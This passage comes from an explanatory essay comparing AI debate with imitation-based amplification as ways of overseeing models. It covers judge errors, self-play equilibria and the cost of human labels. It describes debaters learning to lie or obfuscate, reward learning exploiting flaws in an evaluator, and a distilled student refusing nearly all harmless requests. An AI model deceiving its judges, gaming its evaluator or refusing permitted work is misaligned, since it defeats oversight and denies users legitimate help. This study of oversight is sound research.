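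Barnes thought many of the problems people first notice with debate are fixable, though she wasn't confident it would be safe overall. Developers could ban some kinds of rhetoric, have separate monitors look for manipulation, or stop training before the debaters find the most persuasive arguments possible.

### Judges who believe what they like

If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because his reply may rest on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues respond that the PSPACE argument implies that once judges are good enough, the debaters' ability becomes the main limit, and that nobody yet knows whether people are good enough. If they aren't, several judges could vote, better judges could have more weight, or developers could train people to judge and identify the questions people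 can't be trusted to judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested some of this with 507 participants. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", and roughly half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Some participants chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one claim, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

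Combining individual judgments by weighted vote also helped, and the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

This is encouraging, but even the weighted vote was wrong about a third of the time. The debaters also had not trained against these judges, so they could not have learned which false beliefs were easiest to exploit. AI judges did worse, which matters because human verdicts are too expensive to collect for every training debate. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, it chose the correct claim 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. Results for other models were mixed, and debate helped some of them.

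Voting can cancel mistakes that judges make independently, but not ones that nearly all of them share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies these shared errors as a weak point for debate and proposes changes to the protocol meant only to reduce the problem.

### Cycling between honesty and lying

If both debaters learn to be honest and to catch lies, they may lose the ability to catch lies once there are none left to catch. A debater who went back to lying would then win for a while. Irving and colleagues describe this cycle and know of no theory that explains why self-play should converge. They note that training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents the cycle, because a liar would then meet old versions that can still catch lies. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool, and later versions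 worked without one. Other competitive games have the same problem, so researchers could apply any solution they find there to debate.

A toy game with invented numbers shows how the trouble could start. A debater can be honest and vigilant, honest but careless, or a liar. Vigilant debaters always beat liars, and liars always beat careless debaters. If the two honest styles tie, vigilance on both sides is an equilibrium, but nothing stops the debaters from drifting into carelessness. Suppose instead that the careless debater beats the vigilant one 55% of the time, because it spends every statement on its own case instead of checking its opponent's. Each style then beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. At the only equilibrium, each debater lies about 5% of the time and splits the rest equally between the two honest styles. A small disadvantage to vigilance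 is enough to make some lying part of the best strategy, even though the judge is never wrong about a lie that someone points out.

Rock-paper-scissors is also the standard example of a game in which self-play can circle forever, as *DiffFP* (2025) notes. Most guarantees for zero-sum games concern averages. If both players learn with little *regret*, meaning that no single fixed strategy would have done much better over the whole run, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) distinguishes this from the stronger property that their final strategies approach one.

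The difference between a player's average play and its latest version can be as large as possible even in a very simple game. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player always makes the best reply to the opponent's record so far. Over time, both show heads about half the time, which is the equilibrium. But at any moment each has settled on one side, and an opponent who knew which side would be certain to win. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that reporting only the last version from such a run means reporting the worst thing the run produced.

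This is a serious problem for debate because developers usually deploy the final version of a model, with no opponent to challenge its answers. Even if the model was honest on average during training, the run could end at a point when it was lying. Developers could instead draw each answer from a randomly chosen earlier version, but they would have to keep many versions, including some that lie.

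Newer training methods try to make the final version converge by holding each player close to a reference strategy. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) uses a running average of the player's own past strategies as the reference. Savcı proves that this makes play converge if it starts near an equilibrium, and conjectures that play converges from any starting point if the pull toward the reference is weak enough.

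Debaters also have far more possible moves than players of pennies. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies games with N possible statements in which a player can always find the best reply to its opponent's past play. In the worst case, any efficient learning method still has regret that grows with √N. If the player adds random noise to the rewards before choosing its reply, regret after T rounds grows only with √(T ln N). For statements 100 bits long, √N is about 10¹⁵, while ln N is about 69. The researchers also added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 about 100 reading questions. The judge, also GPT-3.5, picked the right answer more often, but the improvement was barely significant and the experiment didn't train the debaters.

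### Play that is only close to equilibrium

No real training run reaches perfect play. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near an equilibrium would still try to be honest, and would sometimes miss an argument without meaning to mislead. They call this "far from a solid argument". They expect a lot to depend on the judge's instructions, especially on how much credit the judge gives for making a better argument compared with exposing a flaw.

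In the 80% example, a debater who switches from lying to honesty raises its chance of winning by 30 percentage points on each question where both sides were lying. If training stops when neither debater could raise its overall win rate by more than one point, both could still be lying on one question in thirty. Those could be the questions that matter most, because the bound doesn't restrict which questions they lie on.

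A debater who is losing also has a reason to gamble. In Go, a player who is behind may start a risky fight, since losing by more is no worse than losing by a little, and a losing debater might try a misleading argument for the same reason. Irving and colleagues suggest replacing the simple win or loss with a score between −1 and 1, which would penalize gambles that make the expected result worse. The judge would then have to decide both who won and how well each side did.

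Later work builds some of these limits into its definition of success. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* counts a protocol as successful if the answering debater is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires honesty to be the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power, so that training has some chance of reaching it. In its summary of the sketch, UK AISI limits the overall safety claim to low-stakes settings. Even there, the claim depends on good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and some guarantee that training explores enough strategies to find the honest ones.

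## What each objective teaches a model that falls short

Hubinger's argument for imitation is about a model that copies the assisted human perfectly. Real models will make mistakes, just as real debaters will fall short of equilibrium, and the training objective determines which mistakes are penalized most. An imperfect model can therefore learn very different behavior from imitation than from reward, even if the same human supervises both.

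### A robot that copies only the failures

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the Arbital website, Paul Christiano considers an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does that. Such a system appeals because it would never do anything the user wouldn't do. Christiano thinks several obvious objections have answers. If people are bad at the task, for example, the system could copy a human who has an AI assistant, which is the idea behind Amp(M).

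Imitation can go wrong when the system can't do what the human does. Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail almost exactly as she does. To match her as often as possible, the robot would have to fail every time, because a collapse matches what she does 5% of the time and a slow success never does.

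Changing the measure of closeness doesn't help much. The standard measure, *KL divergence*, compares two probability distributions and has two directions. Forward KL, which the imitation loss minimises, is large when the student rarely does something the teacher often does. Reverse KL is large when the student often does something the teacher rarely does. The trainer wants a slow success, but both directions favour failure. If the robot has some tiny, fixed chance of a quick success, it minimises forward KL by failing the rest of the time. Under reverse KL, any chance of a slow success makes the divergence infinite, since the human never stacks slowly, while constant failure gives a divergence of only ln 20, or about 3.

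Christiano's response is to fall back on maximisation. The trainer could reward the robot for the result, or a person could rate how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He thought this was the only response people understood at the time, but he still hoped to repair direct imitation because maximisation has its own problems.

### When the assisted human outgrows the model

One reader doubted that a capable model would lack the capacity to imitate a person. Christiano explained that he was mostly thinking of a model that imitates an assisted human. The reader also suggested using a measure under which a slow success is closer to a quick success than a collapse is. That would work for blocks, but nobody has a good measure of the distance between two long answers in English.

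An assisted human gets better every time M does, but M's network stays the same size. If M could match a lawyer working with ten copies of M, the next round would give her ten copies of the improved M, and M would have to match her again. Eventually she can do things that M can't represent. Wei Dai gave this as a reason why Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up reasoning tasks, moved from imitation towards approval-based training. Dai was summarising an email exchange with Christiano, Hubinger and William Saunders, but Christiano also made the point himself in the online discussion of the debate paper by Irving and colleagues. He wrote that a model would never have enough capacity to imitate an amplified expert exactly, and that a robot that roughly copies the movements for picking up a glass may well miss the glass.

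Wei Dai suggested that the assisted human could simplify her answers, as a teacher does for a child. She could make them harder until M stopped learning well, then make them easier again and try another way. He said he never got a reply on this point.

Christiano had described a similar repair in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. Hugh, a human, and Arthur, an AI system, do the same task, and Eva, another AI system, tries to tell their work apart. Hugh must complete the task while trying to make Eva think he is Arthur, and Arthur tries to make her think he is Hugh. With the blocks, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds, giving Arthur a success he could copy. The repair only works for tasks that both can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur won't learn to move at all. Hugh also has to understand what Eva is looking for, and he may need AI assistance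 to do so.

### Twenty steps or three

An example with invented numbers shows how the problem could arise in a reasoning task. An assisted human has two ways to solve a problem. Her long method takes 20 steps and is right 90% of the time, while her short method takes 3 steps and is right 80% of the time, so she uses the long one. M can carry out either method, but it gets each step right only 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer.

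| | Long method | Short method |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted human's success rate | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that M gets every step right | 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% | 0.95³ ≈ 86% |
| M's success rate | 0.90 × 0.36 ≈ 32% | 0.80 × 0.86 ≈ 69% |

Imitation teaches M the long method. If M always starts on the long method and gives each of the human's 20 steps a probability of 0.95, its loss on one of her solutions is 20 × 0.051, or about 1.0. A more useful model, which starts on the short method 99% of the time and is right about 68% of the time, would have a loss of about 5.6 on the same solution, because it gives her way of starting only a 1% chance. A reward for right answers would favour the short method, provided that whoever gives the reward can recognise a right answer.

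The long method is the better choice only if M gets each step right more than 99.3% of the time. For a model that reliable, imitation works better than reward because it trains M directly on the human's 90% method, while reward might leave M still using a short method it found early.

The example assumes that M copies the steps. When M learns only the final answer, as in the contract archive, it can reach that answer by any method, so it need not work through 20 steps. The problem is therefore most serious when the answer itself is long, such as a proof, a program or a detailed plan.

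Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study learners that can't copy an expert everywhere. Such a learner must make some mistakes, and it has to try things out to discover which ones are serious. They describe a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get there, so practising the second half is little use. They recommend aiming for the best behaviour the learner can carry out, which here is the short method. Their algorithms still learn from an expert's demonstrations, so practice and imitation can be combined.

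### What happens to small students

Experiments on ordinary distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, show a similar pattern. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of each model learned from long solutions that included reflection and second thoughts, and another from concise ones. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests for four of the models. A model's size is the number of adjustable values in its network.

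| Student model | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The small models learned more from the short solutions, and the large ones from the long solutions. This supports Wei Dai's idea of adjusting the lessons to the student, but it doesn't show that reward would have done better, because both groups learned by imitation. When Li and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter model one long solution for every four short ones, its score rose to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Small models that specialised in mathematics also had less trouble with long solutions, which suggests that size isn't the only factor.

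*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites other work with the same result, in which small students got sharply worse after training on even a small set of long examples. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that a gap exists but questions whether the usual tests reflect realistic use and how much the gap matters in practice.

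There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble with long answers. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study models that learn to copy text one word or word fragment at a time. If the model can represent its teacher exactly, its errors need not grow with the length of the text, but if it can't, training can choose a model whose error is larger than that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the length. They prove that no objective that adds up a loss for each step can avoid this in general. A different kind of method can, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

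One remedy is to let the student write the answers and have the teacher correct them, so that the student learns from its own mistakes. But this can also reproduce the failure of the block-stacking robot. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) used this method to train a small Qwen model to match a larger one. The teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests, but the student refused nearly all of them when it was trained to match the teacher over whole answers.

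Strauss and colleagues show that this kind of training acts as if the teacher's preferences were

q(v) ∝ p(v) · e^(−D(v))

Here p(v) is the probability that the teacher would choose v as the next word, and D(v) is the reverse KL between student and teacher over everything that follows v. Training therefore pushes the student toward openings after which it already matches the teacher. For example, if the student matches the teacher perfectly after starting to refuse, but D is 5 after it starts to help, the teacher's 17.5% refusal rate becomes a target of about 97%. Refusals are probably easy to match because they are short and formulaic, just as knocking over the pile was easy for the robot.

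Training that compared student and teacher one word at a time didn't have this problem. There, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better when the student was already fairly competent, especially if the teacher was far more capable. But reverse KL had trouble teaching programming interfaces that were newer than the student, while forward KL taught them successfully. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) explains that reverse KL lets a limited student concentrate on the teacher's behaviours it can manage. In the 20-step example, this could lead M to the short method if the assisted human sometimes used it, but reverse KL would rule the method out if she never did. The paper also proves that common versions of this training can settle on a bad student, because a good student may be scored on its mistakes in situations that only the bad one regularly gets into.

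### What a debate teaches an imperfect debater

A debater can use the short method even if no human ever has, because its reward depends only on the judge's verdict. The risk is that a false answer may be easier to defend than a true one.

Take a proposer who earns a reward when the judge accepts its answer. Left alone, the judge accepts 80% of true answers and 90% of false ones, since a liar can say whatever sounds best. Now add a critic. Let s be the share of accepted true answers that criticism overturns, and c the same share for false answers. Honesty pays if

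0.8(1 − s) > 0.9(1 − c)

If s = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the judge accepts a true answer 64% of the time and a false one 45% of the time, so the proposer learns to tell the truth. If s and c are both 0.2, the judge still accepts a true answer 64% of the time but accepts a false one 72% of the time, so the proposer learns to lie. In this second case, the critic makes the judge more sceptical of every answer without helping her tell true from false. With s at 0.2, c has to exceed about 0.29 for the proposer to learn to tell the truth.

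Debate can therefore reward honesty more than lying even when an imperfect critic misses most lies. But c is an average, and the proposer chooses which lies to tell. If criticism overturns 90% of accepted lies of one kind and 10% of another, equally common kind, the average is still 50%. The judge would then accept lies of the second kind 81% of the time, compared with 64% for the truth. Reward would teach the proposer to tell those lies, just as it would teach M to use the short method.

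True answers also lose support under criticism. In the discussion of the debate paper, Wei Dai pointed out that an honest debater with limited time will overstate some points and understate others. The opponent can then attack only the most overstated one. If an honest answer makes ten points and each has a 95% chance of being sound, there is a 40% chance that at least one is flawed. When a single refuted point decides the debate, a critic who always finds the flaw raises s to 0.4, and honesty is the better strategy only if c exceeds about 0.47. Christiano was fairly optimistic that a change to the rules could stop this cherry-picking.

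Short debates have their own bias towards answers that people can settle quickly. Wei Dai gave the example of debaters who write software but don't have room to explain why its design is good. They would instead write small, fast programs, because those qualities are easy to argue for. Irving agreed, but added that it could also be called a bias towards answers people can be confident of, and that it was unclear which description was more accurate.

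A critic may also miss a lie because checking it takes too much work. One commenter noted that a debater could run a long computation before the debate and lie about the result, and the critic wouldn't have time to repeat it. In self-play, both debaters are the same network, but Christiano didn't think this was a large advantage, because a model may be better at arguing one side of a question than the other.

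### Must the human know how to break codes?

Wei Dai also considered the task of designing a secure cryptosystem, a method for keeping messages secret, which involves trying to break each candidate design. He argued that in imitative distillation, the human has to show how to split the codebreaking into subquestions. She would seemingly have to be an expert codebreaker, and even then M would learn only known kinds of attack, unless she could use her assistants to invent new ones. In debate or approval-based training, she only has to recognise a successful attack, which seems much easier.

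Christiano doubted that the human had to be an expert. A non-expert could ask two copies of M to solve the problem, generate a random candidate herself, and keep the best of the three. M would then learn to copy her choice. According to Christiano, this reproduces reinforcement learning within imitation, using roughly the same amount of computation.

His recipe can work surprisingly fast in theory. If the human always recognises a working attack and M copies her perfectly, each round slightly more than doubles M's chance of success while that chance is small. If a random candidate works one time in a million, M would succeed about 65% of the time after 20 rounds and about 98% after 22. In practice, M can't learn from an attack that nobody has found yet, and finding the first one would take about a million tries. Nobody will break a good modern cipher by guessing at random, so for serious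 codebreaking the human would need a better source of ideas.

Christiano accepted that his recipe is dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, because it selects whatever the evaluator rates best. He wanted a safer way to split the problem, but he didn't see why finding one would take an expert codebreaker either. He also agreed that trial and error is sometimes the only option. In those cases, the human would need assistants to make the candidates or the evaluation safe, and reinforcement learning would need the same protection.

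In a separate exchange, Wei Dai worried that reinforcement learning would eventually find and exploit any flaw in the evaluator. Christiano replied that developers have to fix such flaws anyway, because a competitive system also needs to search for good answers after training. Wei Dai answered that a search the human runs herself is still likely to be safer, because she knows the particular problem and can decide how many candidates to test and avoid ones that might exploit a flaw in her own judgment. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, he argued, searches blindly, under limits its designer set in advance.

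Christiano seems right that imitation doesn't strictly require an expert codebreaker. But without one, his method relies, as debate does, on the ability to recognise a good answer, so Hubinger's reason for preferring imitation no longer clearly applies. Wei Dai's point still holds for any attack that is easy to recognise but hard to find, which can be taught more directly with a reward than by imitation.

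Designing the cipher is harder to judge than breaking it, because the human has to decide that no practical attack exists. Christiano thought debate's main advantage was in choosing which subquestions to train on. If the design has one weak component, imitation may never train M on a question about that component, while debate gives the critic an incentive to look for the weakness. If the critic misses it, the judge will probably accept the design, and the proposer will earn the same reward as for a secure one.

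## How much human input and computation each route needs

Both methods are meant to save human time by using computation. Their efficiency depends on four things: how many times a person has to act, how much the model can learn from each action, how many model calls training requires, and how many updates the model needs. A method can do well on some of these and badly on others.

### The cost of one archive question

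The comparison below covers both methods for a single question about the contract archive. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| | Imitative distillation | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| What the lawyer does | Asks ten subquestions, reads ten replies, writes an answer | Reads one paragraph, names the winner |
| Information in her answer or verdict | At most one bit | At most one bit |
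| Model calls | 10 replies | 8 statements, four from each side |
| Updates needed | Unknown | Unknown |

Ten calls are enough only because M has already trained on the smaller parts of the archive. Without distillation, all 11,111 questions in the tree would have to be answered.

A person has more to do in imitative distillation than in debate. Irving and colleagues split amplification into asking subquestions, combining the replies and answering directly, and a person has to demonstrate the first two, whereas in debate a person only has to judge. In both methods, a model trained on the person's decisions can take over most of this work, so the amount of human input depends largely on how quickly that model learns. Irving and colleagues expect a model of the judge to need less data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Developers can check the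 judge model by showing it and a person the same debate and comparing their verdicts.

### How much a label teaches

A demonstration carries more information than a verdict when the answer is long, but not when it is one word. If the lawyer writes a memo of 1,000 *tokens* (words or word fragments), training can compare M's prediction with her choice at every token, whereas saying which of two memos is better gives only one verdict for the whole text.

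In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines estimates the size of this difference. Ordinary text holds about one bit per token for a language model, so the memo holds up to about 1,000 bits. For reinforcement learning, he considers *policy gradient* methods, in which each update is a direction multiplied by a score. The direction depends only on what the model wrote, so anything the update reveals about the judge's standards must come from the score:

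I(G; R) ≤ H(score)

Here G is the update, R is the unknown rule that decides the reward, I(G; R) is the information that G carries about R, and H is the information in the score. A score with B possible values carries at most log₂ B bits, so a win-or-loss result carries at most one bit, however long the debate was. The graded score that Irving and colleagues suggested to discourage gambling could carry more, up to 4.4 bits with 21 levels between −1 and 1.

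A verdict on which of two debaters won carries at most one bit of information, and many carry less. If a debater wins 99% of the time, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, because the result is easy to predict. A model that never earns a reward learns nothing. Self-play helps because two evenly matched copies each win about half their debates.

Schulman's experiments fit the estimate. He trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. He used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. In reinforcement learning, an add-on with only 3 million adjustable values did as well as training the whole model. In supervised learning, small add-ons did worse than training the whole model once the dataset became too large for them. Thinking Machines cautions that the one-bit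 limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. The figure for text is also high, because it counts the information needed to memorise the text, which is more than a model needs to learn something useful from it.

A demonstration also takes longer to produce than a verdict. Suppose the memo takes the lawyer an hour and a verdict takes her two minutes. In an hour she could give 30 verdicts, containing at most 30 bits in total, or write one memo containing up to 1,000. The memo still provides far more information per hour, although much of it concerns her choice of words, and none of it helps with a clause she has overlooked.

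So the number of bits in a training signal is a poor guide to its value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that reinforcement learning works well on language models even though a single reward may follow hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out a weakness in each kind of signal. A verdict of success or failure applies equally to every token, so it doesn't show which decision mattered. A teacher's token-by-token signal shows what the teacher would prefer, which may not be what helps this student finish the task. For example, a student that can't carry out a 20-step method gets many bits from a demonstration of it, but would do better without most of them.

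### Does feedback on every word speed up training?

In on-policy distillation, which Kevin Lu tested in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the student writes its own attempt and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would be to write it. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the teacher can give probabilities for tokens the student didn't choose, whereas a reward for a right answer covers only the attempt the student made.

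Lu first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Overall, distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because it could work with shorter attempts and smaller batches. In another run, the student came close to the teacher's level after 5,120 attempts at a single problem.

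This is good evidence that detailed feedback can save training steps, but imitative distillation would probably save less. Lu started with an existing teacher whose strategy had already been found through reinforcement learning. He suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a strategy, and that distillation is a shortcut once the search has succeeded. In imitative distillation, there is no better teacher until the human and several copies of M work out better answers together, and that search requires computation for the model calls.

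The assisted human also writes her own answer, whereas Lu's teacher scored the student's answers. That makes imitative distillation more like ordinary distillation from written solutions, which did much worse in Lu's comparison. After training on 400,000 solutions, a student scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. Thinking Machines extrapolated that it would need about 2 million solutions to reach 70%. Training on that many would take roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning the Qwen team used to bring a similar model to 68%. On-policy distillation reached 70% with 9 to 30 times less computation than training on 2 million solutions, depending on whether the computation used to write the solutions is included.

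Both kinds of distillation gave feedback on every token, so most of this saving must have come from giving that feedback on the student's own attempts. A stand-in for the lawyer could score M's attempts in the same way, but M would then copy the stand-in's errors along with its knowledge. Lu's results come from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Debate would need a judge to evaluate several statements to produce a reward, so each attempt would take more computation than in his reinforcement-learning runs.

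### Finding the paragraph that matters

A small amount of human input helps much more if someone knows where to direct it. Suppose exactly one paragraph in the archive lets the buyer cancel, and M has wrongly answered "no". If the lawyer checks one paragraph at random, her chance of finding it is 1 in 10,000. If she keeps checking and never repeats a paragraph, she will need about 5,000 checks on average, or four weeks of reading.

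A critic who knows where the paragraph is can lead the lawyer to it in four choices, each among ten options. Each choice carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the critic contributes about 13.3 bits and the lawyer contributes one. No other debate design could use far fewer bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an answer depends on all *n* bits, the judge must inspect at least log₂ *n* bits of evidence and argument, which is also 13.3 for 10,000 paragraphs. A judge who picks at random what to inspect and accepts being wrong up to a third of the time can reduce this minimum by about three bits at most.

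This difference is the reason for Christiano's worry that imitation training may never reach a deep error. He told Irving and others that in 2015 this worry was his main argument for debate.

Suppose M misreads a rare kind of cancellation clause, which appears in one paragraph in 10,000 and is the only kind in the archives. If the lawyer labels 5,000 random paragraphs for imitation, there is a 61% chance that none contains the clause. Even if one does, it will hardly change the average loss. But about 63% of whole archives contain the clause somewhere. In 5,000 debates about different archives, a critic who recognises the clause could point it out in about 3,200, and the lawyer would still read only one paragraph per debate.

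Christiano noted that the critic learns to do this only if training treats the whole debate as one task. The critic gets no reward for choosing volume 7 until the lawyer has read the paragraph. If it picks the right volume and chapter but the wrong section, it loses, and the loss penalizes the good choices along with the bad one. Amplification avoids this problem by giving feedback at every step.

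The lawyer can also do better than checking at random. She can ask M, "What subquestion should I ask next?", a possibility Christiano mentions, or the designer can put more unusual clauses into the pool of training questions. Both remedies require M or the designer to already be able to identify roughly where the problems are, and the imitation loss doesn't reward M for searching for them.

Debate has a similar problem when no debater knows about the paragraph. A critic that can only guess finds it once in 10,000 debates. In the rest, the proposer's false "no" wins, and training reinforces it. If the critic knew only the right volume, its chances would improve to one in 1,000. The critic could instead read all 10,000 paragraphs, which takes model calls but no human time. Reading them won't help, though, if the critic misreads the clause in the same way as the proposer, which is quite likely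 in self-play.

### Deep trees and short debates

Another advantage of debate, according to Irving, is that its depth is O(1), while the depth of an amplification tree is O(log *n*). This notation describes how depth grows with the size of the problem, *n*, ignoring constant factors. O(1) means that it doesn't grow. If the holiday example had about a million destinations instead of 1,024, the debate would still need two statements, but the tree would need 20 layers instead of ten. If each human could compare ten replies, six layers would be enough for a million destinations, but the number of layers would still grow with the list.

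Adding layers slows training, because M has to learn each layer before it can give good answers at the next, and lowers accuracy, because errors accumulate on the way up. If each comparison picks the better destination 99% of the time, the best destination survives ten comparisons about 90% of the time and 20 comparisons about 82% of the time. In the debate, the judge makes only one comparison, but the debaters still have to find the best destination among a million, so the search happens inside the models.

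Some questions need a longer debate. A debater can refute Alice's choice by naming one better destination, but can't refute a false average with a single measurement. Irving and colleagues say that even a simple statistic, such as the mean of a large dataset, requires a debate of logarithmic depth, because the debaters have to narrow the dispute in stages, as they did when counting cancellation clauses. The advantage in depth therefore applies mainly to questions that a single counterexample can settle.

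Irving's intuitive explanation is that a human may find it hard to ask the subquestion that reveals a flaw. Suppose volume 2 lets the buyer transfer the contract to another company, and volume 9 ends the contract if the company holding it becomes insolvent. Neither clause is a right to cancel, so if the lawyer asks whether each volume contains one, the truthful answer is always "no". Yet a buyer could get out of the deal by transferring it to a company about to fail. Unless a critic points out this combination, the lawyer would have to ask about the two clauses together to discover it, and the archive contains about 50 million pairs of paragraphs.

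According to Irving and colleagues, debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of a human judge, while amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie when a human also has to think of the questions. They add that this difference disappears if amplification trains its questioner to expose errors in the answers, which makes amplification partly a debate.

### Human judgments that don't grow with the problem

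In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras calculate how much work the honest debater and the human each have to do. Take a task that someone could complete in T steps by following written instructions, where some steps ask for a human judgment about a text of length *l*. If the same text always gets the same judgment, there is a debate with cross-examination in which:

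- the honest debater does O(T log T) work
- the judge does O(*l* log T) work
- people make O(1) judgments.

The honest side always wins this debate, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. If a contract takes twice as many steps to analyse, the honest debater's work slightly more than doubles. The number of human judgments stays the same because the judge checks only the step that the critic disputes, as in the 17-bit check of the archive.

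In training, the debaters predict what a person would say at each step, so only the judge's own questions need human labels. After training, the paper proposes keeping the critic running and trusting the proposer's answer unless the critic objects. This needs no human time, but it uses more computation than the 2018 plan, in which the trained model could answer alone.

Real people don't always give the same judgment, so the paper's main theorem covers judgments that vary. At each step, the proposer states the probability that a person would say "yes". In one example, the proposer reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study and gives a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

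The debate now needs O(K²) human judgments, where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's judgments. If the probability of each judgment changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than K points. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that figure.

The number of human judgments is constant, but it can be large. With K equal to 1, the printed protocol requires about 20 million human judgments on the one step the critic challenges, because the judge tests the proposer's probability to within 1/600. The researchers also checked the theorem by computer, using a slightly different protocol with different constants, and they recommend trusting those constants over the printed ones.

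K can also be very large. The archive's answer is "yes" if any paragraph gets a "yes". If no paragraph can get a mistaken "yes", neither can the archive. If each paragraph has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistaken "yes", the archive has a 63% chance of one. That is more than 6,300 times the chance for a single paragraph, so K must be above 6,300 and K² about 40 million or more, whereas reading everything would take 10,000 judgments. The theorem saves human effort only when K is small compared with √T. For this archive, debate saves human effort if lawyers read each paragraph consistently, but the theorem offers no saving if their readings vary even slightly.

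The paper also assumes that the debaters can write out an argument that a person could check completely, given enough time, and that they can predict human judgments very accurately. It allows for random human errors, but leaves open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some kinds of question.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Writing out a complete argument can take a lot of work. For a large program, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece works. Recursive debate avoids this by expanding only the disputed part, but it is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol meant to keep the efficiency of recursion without that vulnerability.

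Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In earlier protocols Bob, as the opponent, chose which subclaim to attack, so he lost if he couldn't find the flaw. In this protocol Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, and Bob wins if neither of them can find one.

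Suppose Alice claims that a program works and divides it into ten parts, one of which contains a bug that neither debater can locate. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being correct. If the parts are independent, the whole program has about a 35% chance of working. To defend her claim, Alice must pick a part and show that 90% is too low, which she can't do reliably without knowing where the bug is. The paper proves that Bob can find suitable probabilities using not much more computation than Alice.

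An honest Alice can lose in the same way. She is guaranteed to be able to win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on whether the main claim is true. A "no" about the archive looks unstable, because it depends on 10,000 separate "no" answers. If Bob gives each of them a probability of 99.99% and treats them as independent, the whole claim has a probability of only 37%, and Alice gains very little by correcting any one of his numbers. She would do better with a different argument, such as one based on a clause stating that all cancellation rights appear in one short schedule. One stable argument is enough, but if none exists, the protocol may reject a true answer. Stability isn't needed to protect against false answers, because an honest Bob can still win on average without it.

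The July 2026 version of the paper reports an error in an earlier version's main theorem, which defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. In the theory, Alice settles on a strategy before Bob responds, because the proof constructs Bob by playing a fixed Alice against herself many times. Ordinary self-play changes both debaters together, so a real training run would only approximate this.

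### Equal labels on a real task

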